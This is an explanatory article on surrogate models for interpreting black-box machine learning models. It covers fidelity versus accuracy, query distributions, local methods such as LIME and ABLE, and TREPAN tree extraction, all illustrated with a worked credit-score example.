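# Surrogate models: explaining a complex model by fitting a simple one to it

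## What a surrogate model is and what it is used for

A surrogate model is a simple model that people fit to the outputs of a complex one to learn how the complex one behaves. The complex model may be a neural network with millions of weights, or the combined votes of several hundred decision trees. Nobody can get a usable description of such a model by following its arithmetic. A formula with four terms or a tree with a dozen nodes is short enough to read, and if its outputs stay close to those of the complex model, it can serve as an approximate account of that model. *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* (2018) lists "proxy" and "shadow" models as other names for surrogates, and "model extraction" for the process of fitting them.

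The complex model, written $f$, is called a black box because the analyst gives it inputs and reads its outputs, ignoring whatever happens in between. Sometimes the analyst has no choice because a vendor keeps the model secret. But a bank that owns its scoring code may also treat the model as a black box because a person can't understand the model by reading the code. The surrogate is written $g$. Fitting $g$ requires only the ability to query $f$, so the same procedure works on any kind of model.

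A surrogate $g$ learns from the outputs of the model it explains, $f$. If $f$ is an ordinary credit model, it learned from records of which borrowers repaid. To build a surrogate of it, the analyst doesn't use those records, but collects a set of inputs, runs $f$ on each one, and fits $g$ to the resulting input-output pairs as though the outputs were the truth. If $f$ rates some group of applicants badly, a good surrogate rates them badly in the same way. A simple model fitted directly to the repayment records would be an alternative to $f$, perhaps a better one, but not a description of it. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) took the surrogate approach with TREPAN, an algorithm that turns a neural network into a decision tree. TREPAN uses the network only to label examples, including artificial ones.

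### A credit score small enough to work by hand

Suppose a lender scores applicants with the formula

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 2\,x_1 x_2,$$

where $x_1$ is income and $x_2$ is the length of the applicant's credit history. Both run from −1 (lowest) to 1 (highest), and unless stated otherwise they are independent and uniform, so every combination is equally likely. The lender approves anyone whose score is above zero. Nobody needs a surrogate for a formula this short, of course. Its use is that the reader can check any claim about $f$ against $f$ itself, which is exactly what people with a real black box cannot do.

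The formula can be rewritten as $x_1(1 + 2x_2)$, so the effect of income depends on credit history. More income raises the score for an applicant with a long history, but lowers it once $x_2$ falls below −0.5, because the bracket turns negative. Suppose an applicant has fairly high income and a short history, at (0.5, −0.8). The score is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the lender refuses. At that point the slope for income is $1 + 2x_2 = -0.6$ and the slope for history is $2x_1 = +1.0$, so a longer history would raise this applicant's score and a higher income would lower it.

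Linear models and decision trees are the usual choices for $g$. A linear model has the form

$$g(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2,$$

and each coefficient is the change in $g$ when its feature rises by one unit and the other stays put. The sign gives the direction of the effect. The size gives its strength, though coefficients are only comparable if the features share a scale, as they do here. The simplest candidate for the credit score is $g = x_1$, with a coefficient of 1 on income and 0 on history. It reads as "income raises the score and history does not matter". A linear model has the same coefficients everywhere, so no choice of numbers would let it express that income helps some applicants and hurts others.

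A reader starts a decision tree at the top, follows the branch whose condition the input meets, and joins the conditions with "and" on the way down. The end point is a leaf. As Sokol explains in *Decision Trees*, the leaf's prediction is the average value of the training cases that ended up there, or the majority class if the task is to classify. In a surrogate tree those are averages of the outputs of $f$. Here is a tree for the credit score, drawn up by hand, that asks first about income and then about history:

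| Income | Credit history | Value at the leaf |
|---|---|---|
| above 0 | above −0.5 | 0.75 |
| above 0 | −0.5 or below | −0.25 |
| 0 or below | above −0.5 | −0.75 |
| 0 or below | −0.5 or below | 0.25 |

The applicant lands in the leaf worth −0.25, close to the true −0.3. The table shows the reversal, since high income goes with a positive score in one row and a negative score in the next. When a feature appears high up and often in a surrogate tree, analysts usually take it to be important to $f$. When two features sit one below the other, analysts usually take them to be a possible interaction, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other. *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* recommends these readings but warns that they have few theoretical guarantees, and advises analysts always to check a surrogate's error before trusting it.

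### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is how closely $g$ reproduces the outputs of $f$ on a stated set of inputs. Accuracy is how closely a model's outputs match what happened, in this case who repaid.

Where the output is a class, such as approve or refuse, the simplest fidelity score is the agreement rate, the share of inputs on which the two models give the same answer:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{number of inputs where } g \text{ and } f \text{ choose the same class}}{\text{number of inputs}}.$$

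Where the output is a number, the usual score is R-squared:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean of } (f(x) - g(x))^2}{\text{variance of } f(x)}.$$

A value of 1 means a perfect copy. A surrogate that always predicts the average output of $f$ scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0. This is the standard R-squared, except that the outputs of $f$ replace the true outcomes.

The error of the surrogate $g = x_1$ is $2x_1x_2$, whose mean square is 4/9, and the variance of $f$ is 7/9, so R-squared is 3/7, or about 0.43. This surrogate approves whenever income is above zero, which matches the lender's decision whenever $x_2$ is above −0.5, so its agreement rate is 75%. The tree does better on both measures. It reproduces every decision, for an agreement rate of 100%, but its R-squared is only 0.56 because applicants in the same leaf have quite different scores and the tree gives them all the same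 number. Whether the tree is a faithful copy therefore depends on whether the question is about decisions or scores.

Neither number involves repayment. On one of Craven and Shavlik's tasks, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins), the extracted tree agreed with the network on 85.7% of test examples (its fidelity) but was correct on 87.6% (its accuracy). The tree must have been right on some examples where the network was wrong, which raised its accuracy but lowered its fidelity. High fidelity with poor accuracy is more worrying. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found that surrogates could match a regression network closely and still lose its accuracy advantage over simpler models. In several cases they predicted the true outcomes worse than a linear model fitted directly to the data. A surrogate with high fidelity is therefore evidence about $f$,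 but learning anything about borrowers requires a separate test.

### The whole model or one prediction

A global surrogate is meant to match $f$ over all the inputs of interest. Both surrogates described so far are global. A local surrogate is meant to match $f$ only near one chosen input, even if it is wrong elsewhere.

For the refused applicant, the slopes already give a local surrogate:

$$g(x) = 0.8 - 0.6\,x_1 + 1.0\,x_2.$$

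At (0.5, −0.8), the surrogate matches the true score of −0.3 exactly. Nearby, at (0.6, −0.7), it gives −0.26 where the true score is −0.24. At the far corner (−1, 1), it gives 2.4 where the true score is −3, which is close to the largest error possible within the score's range of −3 to 3. That error doesn't matter as long as nobody uses the surrogate there.

The coefficient on income is positive in the global surrogate $g = x_1$ and negative in the local one, though both are reasonable summaries of the same model. An adviser who relied on the global surrogate would tell this applicant to earn more, but raising income to 0.6 would lower the score from −0.3 to −0.36. More generally, a global surrogate can smooth away regions where the model behaves differently (*Context-Adaptive Inference*, 2026). Local surrogates are now more familiar, largely because of LIME, which fits a small linear model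 around one prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016).

A surrogate's fidelity should be measured over the same range of inputs that the surrogate is meant to cover. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), for example, scores a local surrogate by drawing 50,000 artificial inputs within a fixed radius of the case being explained and calculating the root mean squared difference between the two models' outputs. Widening the radius changes the surrogate's score.

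### Who uses surrogates

Developers use surrogate models to find faults in complex models. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. A local surrogate for one post showed that the prediction depended on words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Testing on held-out posts did not reveal the problem because they had the same headers. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), recommends surrogates for similar purposes in its *Annexe 3*, including diagnosing and improving models and exposing overfitting and bias.

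Auditors can often only query the model they are auditing. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) used a language model with a calculator to audit models that predict death or dependency in patients. The researchers planted flaws in six of the eight models of each kind. A typical run took 16 minutes. The resulting surrogates differed from the audited models by an average of 0.126 in log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of an event divided by the chance of its absence), compared with 0.186 for surrogates built by an analyst. Around a predicted risk of 50%, 0.126 is a difference of about three percentage points. The surrogates are therefore close on average, but they could still miss a flaw that affects few patients.

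Surrogate models can also help explain decisions to the people they affect. In Austria, a mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The dispute reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice. According to its press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in terms the customer can understand, and handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may also be appropriate to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result, and a local surrogate is one way to produce such an explanation. For the applicant at (0.5, −0.8), the explanation would be that the score reaches zero if credit history rises by 0.3 and income stays the same.

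The words "actually applied" are a problem for anyone who explains decisions by approximation. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) reminded lenders that the law requires specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit, however complex the algorithm. A note in the CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) adds that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model, that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, and that this may be impossible with less interpretable models. The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center's entry on *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The withdrawal did not repeal the statute that the circular interpreted, and the technical point still holds. The ICO's checklist in *Task 3* similarly has organisations acknowledge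 that such tools will not give a full picture of the model, and make that clear to the staff who use them.

Some users want to use the surrogate in place of the complex model. The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* examines whether a generalised linear model, the standard tool of motor insurance pricing, could learn from the predictions of a more powerful machine-learning model and keep that model's predictive power while remaining explainable. The surrogate would set the prices, so its accuracy matters at least as much as its fidelity to the machine-learning model.

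### Engineering emulators

Engineers also use surrogate models, but to save computing time rather than to explain the original model. Their surrogates therefore don't have to be interpretable. For example, a simulation of airflow over a wing can take hours or days, so engineers run it a limited number of times, fit a fast approximation to the results, and query the approximation instead. This kind of surrogate is also called an emulator.

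An emulator does not have to be simple enough for a person to understand, which is the main constraint on an explanatory surrogate. *CFD-driven symbolic regression of RANS transition models* (2026) uses emulators built by Kriging, a method of interpolating between known points, from 1,024 simulation samples for each case. For the average flow speed in one case, the emulator reached an R-squared of 99.99% on samples that were not used to build it. A decision tree with four leaves would not come close to that accuracy on a complicated function.

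The test of success also differs. Engineers often search an emulator for the best design, and a single error can lead them to choose a bad one. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) proves this with an example. Half of all candidate designs are worth 1 and half are worth 0, and the emulator predicts every value correctly except that it rates one worthless design at 1.1. The search picks that design, even though the emulator's R-squared is 0.995 with 1,000 candidates.

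The meaning of "fidelity" also varies. *Axioms for Model Fidelity Evaluation* (2025) uses it to mean closeness to the real system, and one of its axioms is that a surrogate always has less fidelity than the model that generated its data. In work on explanation, fidelity means closeness to $f$ alone, so a surrogate can have perfect fidelity even if $f$ is a terrible model.

### The decisions behind a surrogate

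Anyone who fits a surrogate must choose which inputs to send to $f$, which output to copy, what class of model to use for $g$, how much of $f$ it should cover, and how to score the match. Software sets defaults for most of these choices, so they are easy to overlook.

In the credit score example, these choices change the result considerably. Over all combinations of income and history, $g = x_1$ agrees with the lender 75% of the time. If the analyst queries only applicants whose history is above −0.5, agreement rises to 100%, but the queries miss the reversal that hurts the refused applicant. The four-leaf tree copies the decision perfectly but misses 44% of the variance in the score. A linear model, unlike the tree, cannot show the interaction. The coefficient on income is +1 or −0.6, depending on the scope. For local surrogates, *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends reporting how the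 analyst defined the neighbourhood and for what share of test cases the local fit was acceptable, because readers need both to tell where the coefficients apply.

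## Choosing the inputs to query and the output to copy

The query distribution is the distribution from which the analyst draws inputs for $f$. It matters most when the surrogate is too simple to match $f$ everywhere, as readable surrogates usually are. Fitting then reduces the error where there are many queries, even if that increases the error where there are few.

### Where the inputs can come from

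The easiest inputs to obtain are those the developers used to train $f$. They are realistic but limited in number, and a flexible model may have partly memorised them. In that case, the surrogate copies outputs more confident than those $f$ will give new applicants.

Fresh real inputs avoid that problem. They are also easier to find than fresh training data, because they don't need known outcomes. A lender can use last month's applications before anyone has repaid, and even the applications it refused. But an outside auditor may not have access to such applications, and few of them will come from unusual applicants.

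Otherwise the analyst has to make inputs up. The simplest way is to draw each feature independently from its marginal distribution, the distribution of that feature's values on its own. This requires only a range or a histogram for each feature and can generate unlimited inputs, but it ignores every relationship between the features.

The analyst can keep some of those relationships by fitting a density, a model of how the features vary together, and sampling inputs from it. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, fitted a mixture of Gaussians (bell-shaped distributions) to the training inputs and grew surrogate trees from samples of it. On held-out inputs, these trees had higher fidelity than trees from CART, a standard algorithm that works on a fixed dataset, in all 12 combinations of task and model. For a random forest trained on prostate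 cancer data, the F1 score (which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and is 1 for a perfect copy) was 0.90, against 0.82 for CART. Part of the advantage probably comes from the number of queries, since the algorithm draws new ones for every split. Each Gaussian in the mixture treats the features as independent, so the mixture can only represent a correlation by placing several Gaussians along it.

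Using a density or generative model adds a second model whose validity somebody must check, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out. That model also needs data. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), in *REASONX*, sample uniformly when they estimate the fidelity of a surrogate's rules, partly because a dataset may hold too few cases in the region of interest to fit a density there. They accept that their estimate may differ from fidelity on real data.

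### Applicants who do not exist

Suppose that real applicants always have $x_1$ and $x_2$ within 0.5 of each other, perhaps because people with long credit histories tend to be older and earn more, and that they are spread evenly over the remaining combinations. They fill a diagonal band across the square of all combinations, which has an area of 4. The two corners outside the band are right triangles with legs of 1.5, so their total area is 2.25. If the analyst draws income and history independently, 2.25/4, or 56%, of the queries describe applicants who do not exist, such as the refused applicant at (0.5, −0.8). The four-leaf tree would also have a leaf that no real applicant reaches, for income above 0 and history of −0.5 or below.

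For independent queries, the best linear surrogate is $g = x_1$, with an R-squared of 0.43. On the band, its R-squared is only 0.09. Refitting with queries from the band gives $g = 0.48 + x_1$, which has an R-squared of 0.54 there. The refit changes only the intercept. The first surrogate scores real applicants 0.48 too low on average because the term $2x_1x_2$ is mostly positive when income and history rise and fall together.

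A worse problem is that training does little to determine what a model does outside the band. Imagine a second lender whose model gives the same scores as $f$ inside the band and a score of 0 everywhere else. The two models treat every real applicant identically. On independent queries, however, the best linear surrogate of the second model is

$$g(x) = 0.21 + 0.37\,x_1 + 0.32\,x_2,$$

so credit history has gone from irrelevant to nearly as important as income. With queries from the band, both models have the same surrogate.

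Trained models do differ in this way. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) studied importance scores that shuffle one feature at a time, which breaks its link with the others just as independent sampling does. They note that if a model includes gender and pregnancy, computing such a score would mean querying the model about pregnant men as often as pregnant women. They trained random forests on 200 points where two features had a correlation of 0.9 and only the first affected the outcome. Among the data, the forests' predictions depended on the first feature, but in the empty corners they also changed with the second. A decision tree has to put every input into some leaf, and a leaf that extends into an empty corner takes its average from the data at one end of the band or the other. Neural networks extrapolated differently, and their predictions varied more between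 training runs when the features were correlated.

In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) propose a remedy for such scores that can also generate queries. They convert each feature to a normal distribution, shuffle only the part that the other features cannot predict, and convert back. They prove that the new points follow the same distribution as the real ones if the features have a Gaussian copula, meaning they are jointly normal after the conversion. Real data may not meet that condition.

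Impossible inputs are still useful to query when an analyst wants to know how the model handles them, such as what the lender's model does with a mistyped form. The analyst should fit and score a separate surrogate for those inputs, because a surrogate fitted to a mix of possible and impossible inputs describes neither group well.

### Does realistic sampling raise fidelity?

In *Causality-Aware Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations*, Cinquini and Guidotti (2022) tested realistic queries in a version of LIME called CALIME. Their motivating example is a bank refusing a loan to a 24-year-old with a high-school education. LIME changes features while ignoring how they depend on each other, so it may query the model about the same 24-year-old with a doctorate. CALIME first estimates these dependencies from data. When it changes a person's age, it recomputes the education level to match.

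R-squared rose from 0.489 to 0.683 on red wine data, from 0.650 to 0.726 on breast cancer data and from 0.398 to 0.453 on image segments, but only from 0.657 to 0.661 on banknotes. The queries also lay closer to real records. These gains are hard to interpret because Cinquini and Guidotti scored each method on its own queries, and some sets of queries are easier to fit than others. In the credit example, the best linear surrogate scores 0.43 on the square and 0.54 on the band, although $f$ is the same formula in both.

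Khadka, Lei and colleagues (*ABLE*, 2025) ran a larger comparison on 18 neural networks, three kinds for each of six datasets. The table gives the average R-squared of the local surrogates for the plainest kind of network and for all 18 networks.

| Dataset | LIME | CALIME | ABLE with gradients | ABLE with queries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit default | 0.412 | 0.313 | 0.983 | 0.948 |
| Adult income | 0.738 | 0.562 | 0.932 | 0.842 |
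| Breast cancer | 0.236 | 0.911 | 0.959 | 0.917 |
| Mushrooms | 0.373 | 0.893 | 0.975 | 0.942 |
| Forest cover | 0.026 | 0.559 | 0.972 | 0.863 |
| Cars | 0.721 | 0.719 | 0.986 | 0.959 |
| All 18 networks | 0.502 | 0.612 | 0.906 | 0.831 |

CALIME did better than LIME on average, but worse on all six networks for credit default and income. Cinquini and Guidotti designed it for continuous features, and the credit features in this test are all categorical. This can explain at most part of the gap, because CALIME did well on the mushroom features, which are also categorical. CALIME was also the least stable method. When the researchers slightly changed the case being explained, the overlap between the old and new lists of the five most important features averaged 0.435, compared with 0.878 for LIME. CALIME took about a minute to produce an explanation, while LIME took a fraction of a second.

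ABLE, the method that scored highest, takes random points near the case, without trying to make them realistic, and changes each one as little as possible until $f$ gives it a different class. It then flips the class back in the same way. The two resulting points lie just on either side of the boundary between the classes, and the surrogate is a logistic regression fitted to many such pairs. Three of the four versions use gradients to find the changes, so they need access to the inside of the network, while the fourth needs only queries.

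The ABLE figures have the same weakness as the CALIME ones. Khadka and colleagues scored each method on inputs from its own neighbourhood, which for ABLE are the case plus random noise. A score of 0.906 on such inputs is weak evidence of how well the surrogate would match $f$ on real people. These experiments don't establish that realistic queries raise fidelity in general, so support for realistic queries comes mainly from the argument about what the surrogate describes.

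### Labels, probabilities or log-odds

A classifier can often return a probability or a score as well as a class. Suppose the lender turns the credit score $s$ into a probability of repayment, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. The score is then the log-odds, $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. The lender's cut-off of zero becomes a probability of 0.5, and the refused applicant's score of −0.3 becomes 0.43. The analyst can copy the decision, the probability or the score, and the choice changes the loss, the penalty that the fitting procedure tries to minimize. In the table, $q$ is the surrogate's probability and $g$ is its score.

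| Output of $f$ to copy | Usual loss for one query | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Label $y$ (1 = approve, 0 = refuse) | $-y\log q-(1-y)\log(1-q)$, called cross-entropy | Hides the distance from the boundary |
| Probability $p$ | $(p-q)^2$, or cross-entropy with $p$ in place of $y$ | Squeezes together the near-certain cases |
| Log-odds $s$ | $(s-g)^2$ | Lets extreme cases dominate the fit |

Some systems reveal only their decisions, so an outsider has only labels to fit. The refused applicant is 0.3 away from the nearest approval, so every query closer than that is refused, and a local surrogate fitted to those labels is a constant. ABLE, which trains on labels, avoids this by searching for the boundary. Labels also don't determine the size of the coefficients if a straight line separates the approvals from the refusals perfectly, because a logistic regression can then always lower its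 loss by scaling up all its coefficients. Their size depends instead on the penalty for large coefficients, or on when the fitting stops.

Probabilities preserve differences in the middle of the range more than those near the ends. A rise in the log-odds from 0 to 1 takes the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, while a rise from 2 to 3 takes it only from 0.88 to 0.95. Squared error on probabilities therefore penalizes a surrogate about ten times as much for confusing log-odds of 0 and 1 as for confusing 2 and 3, while squared error on log-odds penalizes both mistakes equally. LIME and CALIME fit linear formulas to probabilities, and these formulas can return values below 0 or above 1.

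Log-odds have no such limits, and they suit models that add up contributions from separate features. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) uses them to measure how removing part of the prompt shifts a language model's answer. But a rise in probability from 0.99 to 0.999, which hardly matters to a lender, adds 2.3 to the log-odds. A random forest whose trees all vote the same way may return a probability of exactly 1, for which the log-odds are infinite. The analyst then has to cap the values, and the cap affects the fit.

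The surrogate should copy the output that its readers will ask about. If they care about both decisions and probabilities, it should pass a test on each. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) includes both tests in its criteria for a faithful surrogate. On held-out data, the two models' probabilities must have a correlation of at least 0.85, and their predicted classes must have a Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of at least 0.8.

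### How many queries to send and which inputs to hold back

The number of queries depends on the number of features and how detailed the surrogate is. Bastani and colleagues used 1,000 queries to estimate each split of a tree for a diabetes model with 384 features, but 200 for a control task with four features. When they repeatedly extracted trees from the diabetes model, any two trees shared an average of 52% of their nodes at 2,000 queries per split and 67% at 20,000.

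Where the queries fall can matter more than how many there are. LIME gives less weight to queries far from the case it explains, and on images most of its queries are so far away that they count for almost nothing. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) sampled close to the image instead. Its explanations were stable with 200 to 400 queries, while LIME's at the default setting were still unstable with more than 2,000. The advantage was much smaller when Khadka and colleagues tested GLIME on tabular data in 2025. GLIME's stability was 0.903 against LIME's 0.878, and both had an average R-squared of 0.502.

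One way to check whether there were enough queries is to refit the surrogate with twice as many new ones and see whether any part of it that people will read has changed. If so, the original number was too small. But more queries only remove sampling noise. Even an unlimited number of independent queries would still produce $g = x_1$, which has an R-squared of 0.09 on real applicants.

The analyst should set some inputs aside before fitting and measure fidelity only on those, since a large tree can memorise its queries. The held-out inputs should usually be real, even if the surrogate was fitted to generated ones, and should not be used to train $f$ or fit the density. State and colleagues, for instance, found that a tree of depth 3 agreed with a more complex model of people's incomes on 92.1% of held-out cases.

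A larger held-out set gives a more precise estimate of the agreement rate. If the true rate is 75%, an estimate from 1,000 randomly chosen inputs will fall within 2.7 percentage points of it 95% of the time. With 10,000 inputs, the margin shrinks to about 0.8 points.

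## Fitting a decision tree to a whole model

The simplest way to build a global surrogate tree is to collect inputs, label each one with the output of $f$, and run a standard tree-growing algorithm on the labelled set with a limit on the tree's size. The usual algorithm is CART (classification and regression trees), which dates from 1984.

### The credit score as CART would copy it

CART starts with all the inputs in one node. It tries every feature and every threshold, makes the cut that leaves the outputs on each side least spread out, and then does the same within each side. It never revises an earlier cut, which is why people call the method greedy. For numerical outputs such as the credit score, CART measures spread by the variance.

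Suppose the analyst has unlimited queries, spread evenly over all combinations of income and history. The first cut falls on income at 0. The average score is 0.5 above that point and −0.5 below it, so this single cut gives an R-squared of 0.32. A first cut on history would gain nothing at any threshold, because high and low incomes cancel out at every length of history and leave an average score of 0. History becomes useful once the incomes are apart. In the high-income half, cutting it at 0 separates applicants who average 1 from applicants who average 0, which explains four times as much variance as a second cut on income would. The low-income half is a mirror image, so the tree has these leaves:

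| Income | Credit history | Value at the leaf |
|---|---|---|
| above 0 | above 0 | 1 |
| above 0 | 0 or below | 0 |
| 0 or below | above 0 | −1 |
| 0 or below | 0 or below | 0 |

R-squared is now 0.64, higher than the 0.56 for the earlier hand-drawn tree, which cut history at −0.5. But the hand-drawn tree reproduced all of the lender's decisions, and this one reproduces only 75%. Half the applicants in each short-history leaf have positive scores and half have negative ones, so the leaf is wrong about half of them whichever decision it gives. A reader of this tree would also conclude that income doesn't matter for people with short histories, when its effect changes sign among them.

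With another level of cuts, CART fixes this by cutting both short-history leaves at −0.5. The eight-leaf tree has an R-squared of 0.84 and matches every decision. If the analyst limits the number of leaves rather than the depth, the fix may take more leaves. A program that always makes the cut that explains the most variance would make its next four cuts among applicants with long histories, whose scores vary more, and the reversal would first appear with the ninth leaf.

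The analyst could copy the decisions instead. For classes, CART commonly measures spread by the Gini impurity,

$$1-\sum_y p_y^2,$$

where $p_y$ is the share of the node's inputs that belong to class $y$. It is 0 if all the inputs have the same class and 0.5 if two classes are equally common. The lender approves half of all applicants, so the impurity starts at 0.5. Cutting income at 0 leaves 75% approvals on one side and 25% on the other, with an impurity of 0.375 on each. The best next cut on both sides is history at −0.5, which removes the impurity altogether. This is the hand-drawn tree. Four leaves are therefore enough to show the reversal if the analyst copies decisions, but not if the analyst copies scores.

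Trees for real credit models are much larger. *Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization* (Di Castro and Bertini, 2019) applied the plain recipe to credit-risk data from the scoring company FICO. When $f$ was a neural network, a tree of depth 6 agreed with it on 94.2% of cases but had 101 nodes, and full agreement required 325 nodes. Agreement would probably be lower on new cases, since the paper does not mention holding any cases back for testing.

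Part of the problem is that each leaf holds a single number, so a tree can only approximate a slope with a series of steps. Trees with a linear formula in each leaf, which the next section covers, need fewer steps.

### Why deep nodes run out of data

Each cut divides the inputs, so the program chooses the lower cuts from fewer cases. In the diabetes study by Bastani and colleagues, the training set had 404 patients and 384 features. A tree with 31 nodes has 16 leaves, so the average leaf would contain about 25 of those patients. With so few patients and hundreds of candidate cuts, some cut will separate the high-risk labels from the low-risk ones by chance. The labels contain no noise, since they come straight from $f$, but the lower cuts still end up reflecting which patients happened to be in the training set.

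An analyst who grows a tree on the outputs of $f$ can get more data, while one who grows a tree on repayment records can only stop early or prune. Inputs reach a node exactly when they meet every condition on the path to it, so the analyst with access to $f$ can make up such inputs and run $f$ on them.

The simplest way to generate inputs for a node is rejection sampling, which draws inputs from the whole query distribution and discards those that don't reach the node. If one draw in 500 reaches the node, 20,000 draws leave only about 40 usable inputs. The alternative is to draw only values that meet the conditions on the path to the node.

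### How TREPAN grows its tree

TREPAN, the algorithm that Craven and Shavlik published in 1995, takes the second route. It first labels the network's training examples with the network's outputs. It then keeps a queue of leaves that it may still split, along with the conditions that lead to each one. Before choosing a split, it counts the training examples that reach the leaf and, if there are fewer than a set minimum, queries the network on artificial examples to make up the difference. The minimum was 1,000 in the 1995 experiments, so a leaf with 30 real examples would get 970 artificial ones.

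Craven and Shavlik use the term "oracle" for the component that answers queries. A query can be a complete input or just a set of conditions, such as "income above 0". If it is a set of conditions, the oracle creates an input that meets them by drawing each feature at random from that feature's marginal distribution, then returns the network's class for that input.

This is independent sampling, so it produces applicants who don't exist. Craven's doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), describes a partial remedy. At each node, TREPAN re-estimates the marginal distributions from the training examples that reach it, and uses the new estimates if they differ significantly from those higher up the tree. Suppose again that real applicants always have income and history within 0.5 of each other. Independent draws from the two overall marginals produce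 impossible applicants 53% of the time. After a cut on income at 0, draws from the new marginals do so only 27% of the time, because high earners in the training data never have very short histories. But each re-estimate uses fewer examples, and TREPAN keeps the older distribution when it has too few to detect a difference.

The cuts can combine several conditions. An *m-of-n* test lists $n$ conditions and checks whether at least $m$ of them hold, for example at least two of "income above 0", "history above −0.5" and "no missed payments". An ordinary tree would need five cuts to express that test. TREPAN starts from the best single condition and tries adding others, either keeping $m$ the same or raising it by one, as long as the classes separate better. It never uses a feature in two such tests on the same path, because finding an input that satisfies tests that share features can be computationally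 hard.

Even with that rule, sampling under an m-of-n test is easy to get wrong. The procedure in the thesis picks conditions at random, favouring the likelier ones, until enough of them hold, and then draws the remaining values freely. Craven presents the result as a draw from the features' joint distribution given the test, but the procedure doesn't produce that distribution in his own worked example. In the example, one feature is spread evenly between 0.4 and 1, and another is true half the time. The test requires that the first be below 0.6 or the second be true. Both conditions should hold in 25% of draws, but under his procedure they both hold in 40%.

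TREPAN also chooses the order in which to cut leaves. Most tree programs finish one branch before starting the next, and the order makes no difference to them because they grow the whole tree anyway. TREPAN expects to stop long before the tree is a perfect copy, so it goes first to the leaf $N$ with the highest value of

$$\text{reach}(N)\times\big(1-\text{fidelity}(N)\big),$$

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the leaf and fidelity is the agreement rate among them. A leaf that 40% of inputs reach, with a fidelity of 95%, has a value of 0.02. A leaf that 10% of inputs reach, with a fidelity of 70%, has a value of 0.03 and goes first. Added up over all the leaves, these values give the tree's total disagreement with the network. They measure how much a leaf could improve, however, and not how much the next cut would improve it, so TREPAN may spend cuts on a leaf where no single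 cut helps much.

A leaf leaves the queue for good once TREPAN is confident that nearly all the inputs there have the same class. It keeps querying until it either finds a second class or has seen enough identical answers. The thesis derives the number needed as

$$n = \frac{z^2(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of other classes that the analyst will tolerate and $z$ is the normal-distribution value for the chosen confidence. With a tolerance of 5% and a confidence of 95%, the settings of 1995, that comes to 52 identical answers. A small pocket of different behaviour inside a leaf can easily escape 52 queries. The other stopping rule is a cap on the tree's size, which was 15 internal nodes (nodes that make a cut) in 1995.

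### What TREPAN achieved

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters in DNA, recognising protein-coding stretches of DNA, and predicting the party of members of the US Congress from their votes. For comparison, they grew trees directly on the true labels with C4.5, another standard program. All the percentages below come from test examples.

| Task | Fidelity of TREPAN's tree | Accuracy of network | Accuracy of TREPAN's tree | Accuracy of C4.5 | Internal nodes, TREPAN and C4.5 |
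|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 11.8 and 17.5 |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 9.2 and 11.2 |
| Protein coding | 92.4% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 10.0 and 155.0 |
| Congress votes | 95.9% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 11.2 and 20.1 |

The extracted trees were less accurate than the networks but more accurate than the C4.5 trees on all four tasks, and the advantage over C4.5 was statistically significant on all but the promoters task. Learning from a flawed network worked better than learning directly from the training labels because the network had already smoothed out some of the noise in those labels and could label as many extra examples as TREPAN needed. Craven explains in the thesis that he picked problems on which networks beat decision trees, since there would be little reason to extract a tree otherwise. On a task where C4.5 matches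 the network, copying the network would have no such advantage.

The node counts make TREPAN's trees look simpler than they are, because one m-of-n test may contain many conditions. Measured by the number of conditions, TREPAN's trees were about the same size as C4.5's for votes (20.8 against 20.1) and about twice as large for promoters (23.8 against 11.2). They were much smaller only for protein coding (36 against 155).

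The thesis reports higher fidelity on the same four tasks, from 89.1% on promoters to 96.8% on votes. Craven had raised the minimum sample to 10,000 inputs per node and the cap to 31 internal nodes, and had also changed the sampling and the search for cuts, so we can't tell from the comparison which change helped. He also used the algorithm unchanged to extract trees from groups of 20 networks that diagnosed faults on telephone lines, with 89.3% fidelity.

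The 1995 results don't show whether all this querying produces a closer copy of a network than fitting an ordinary tree to the network's predictions, because the C4.5 trees learned from the true labels. Bastani and colleagues made that comparison in 2017.

### Sampling along the path to a node

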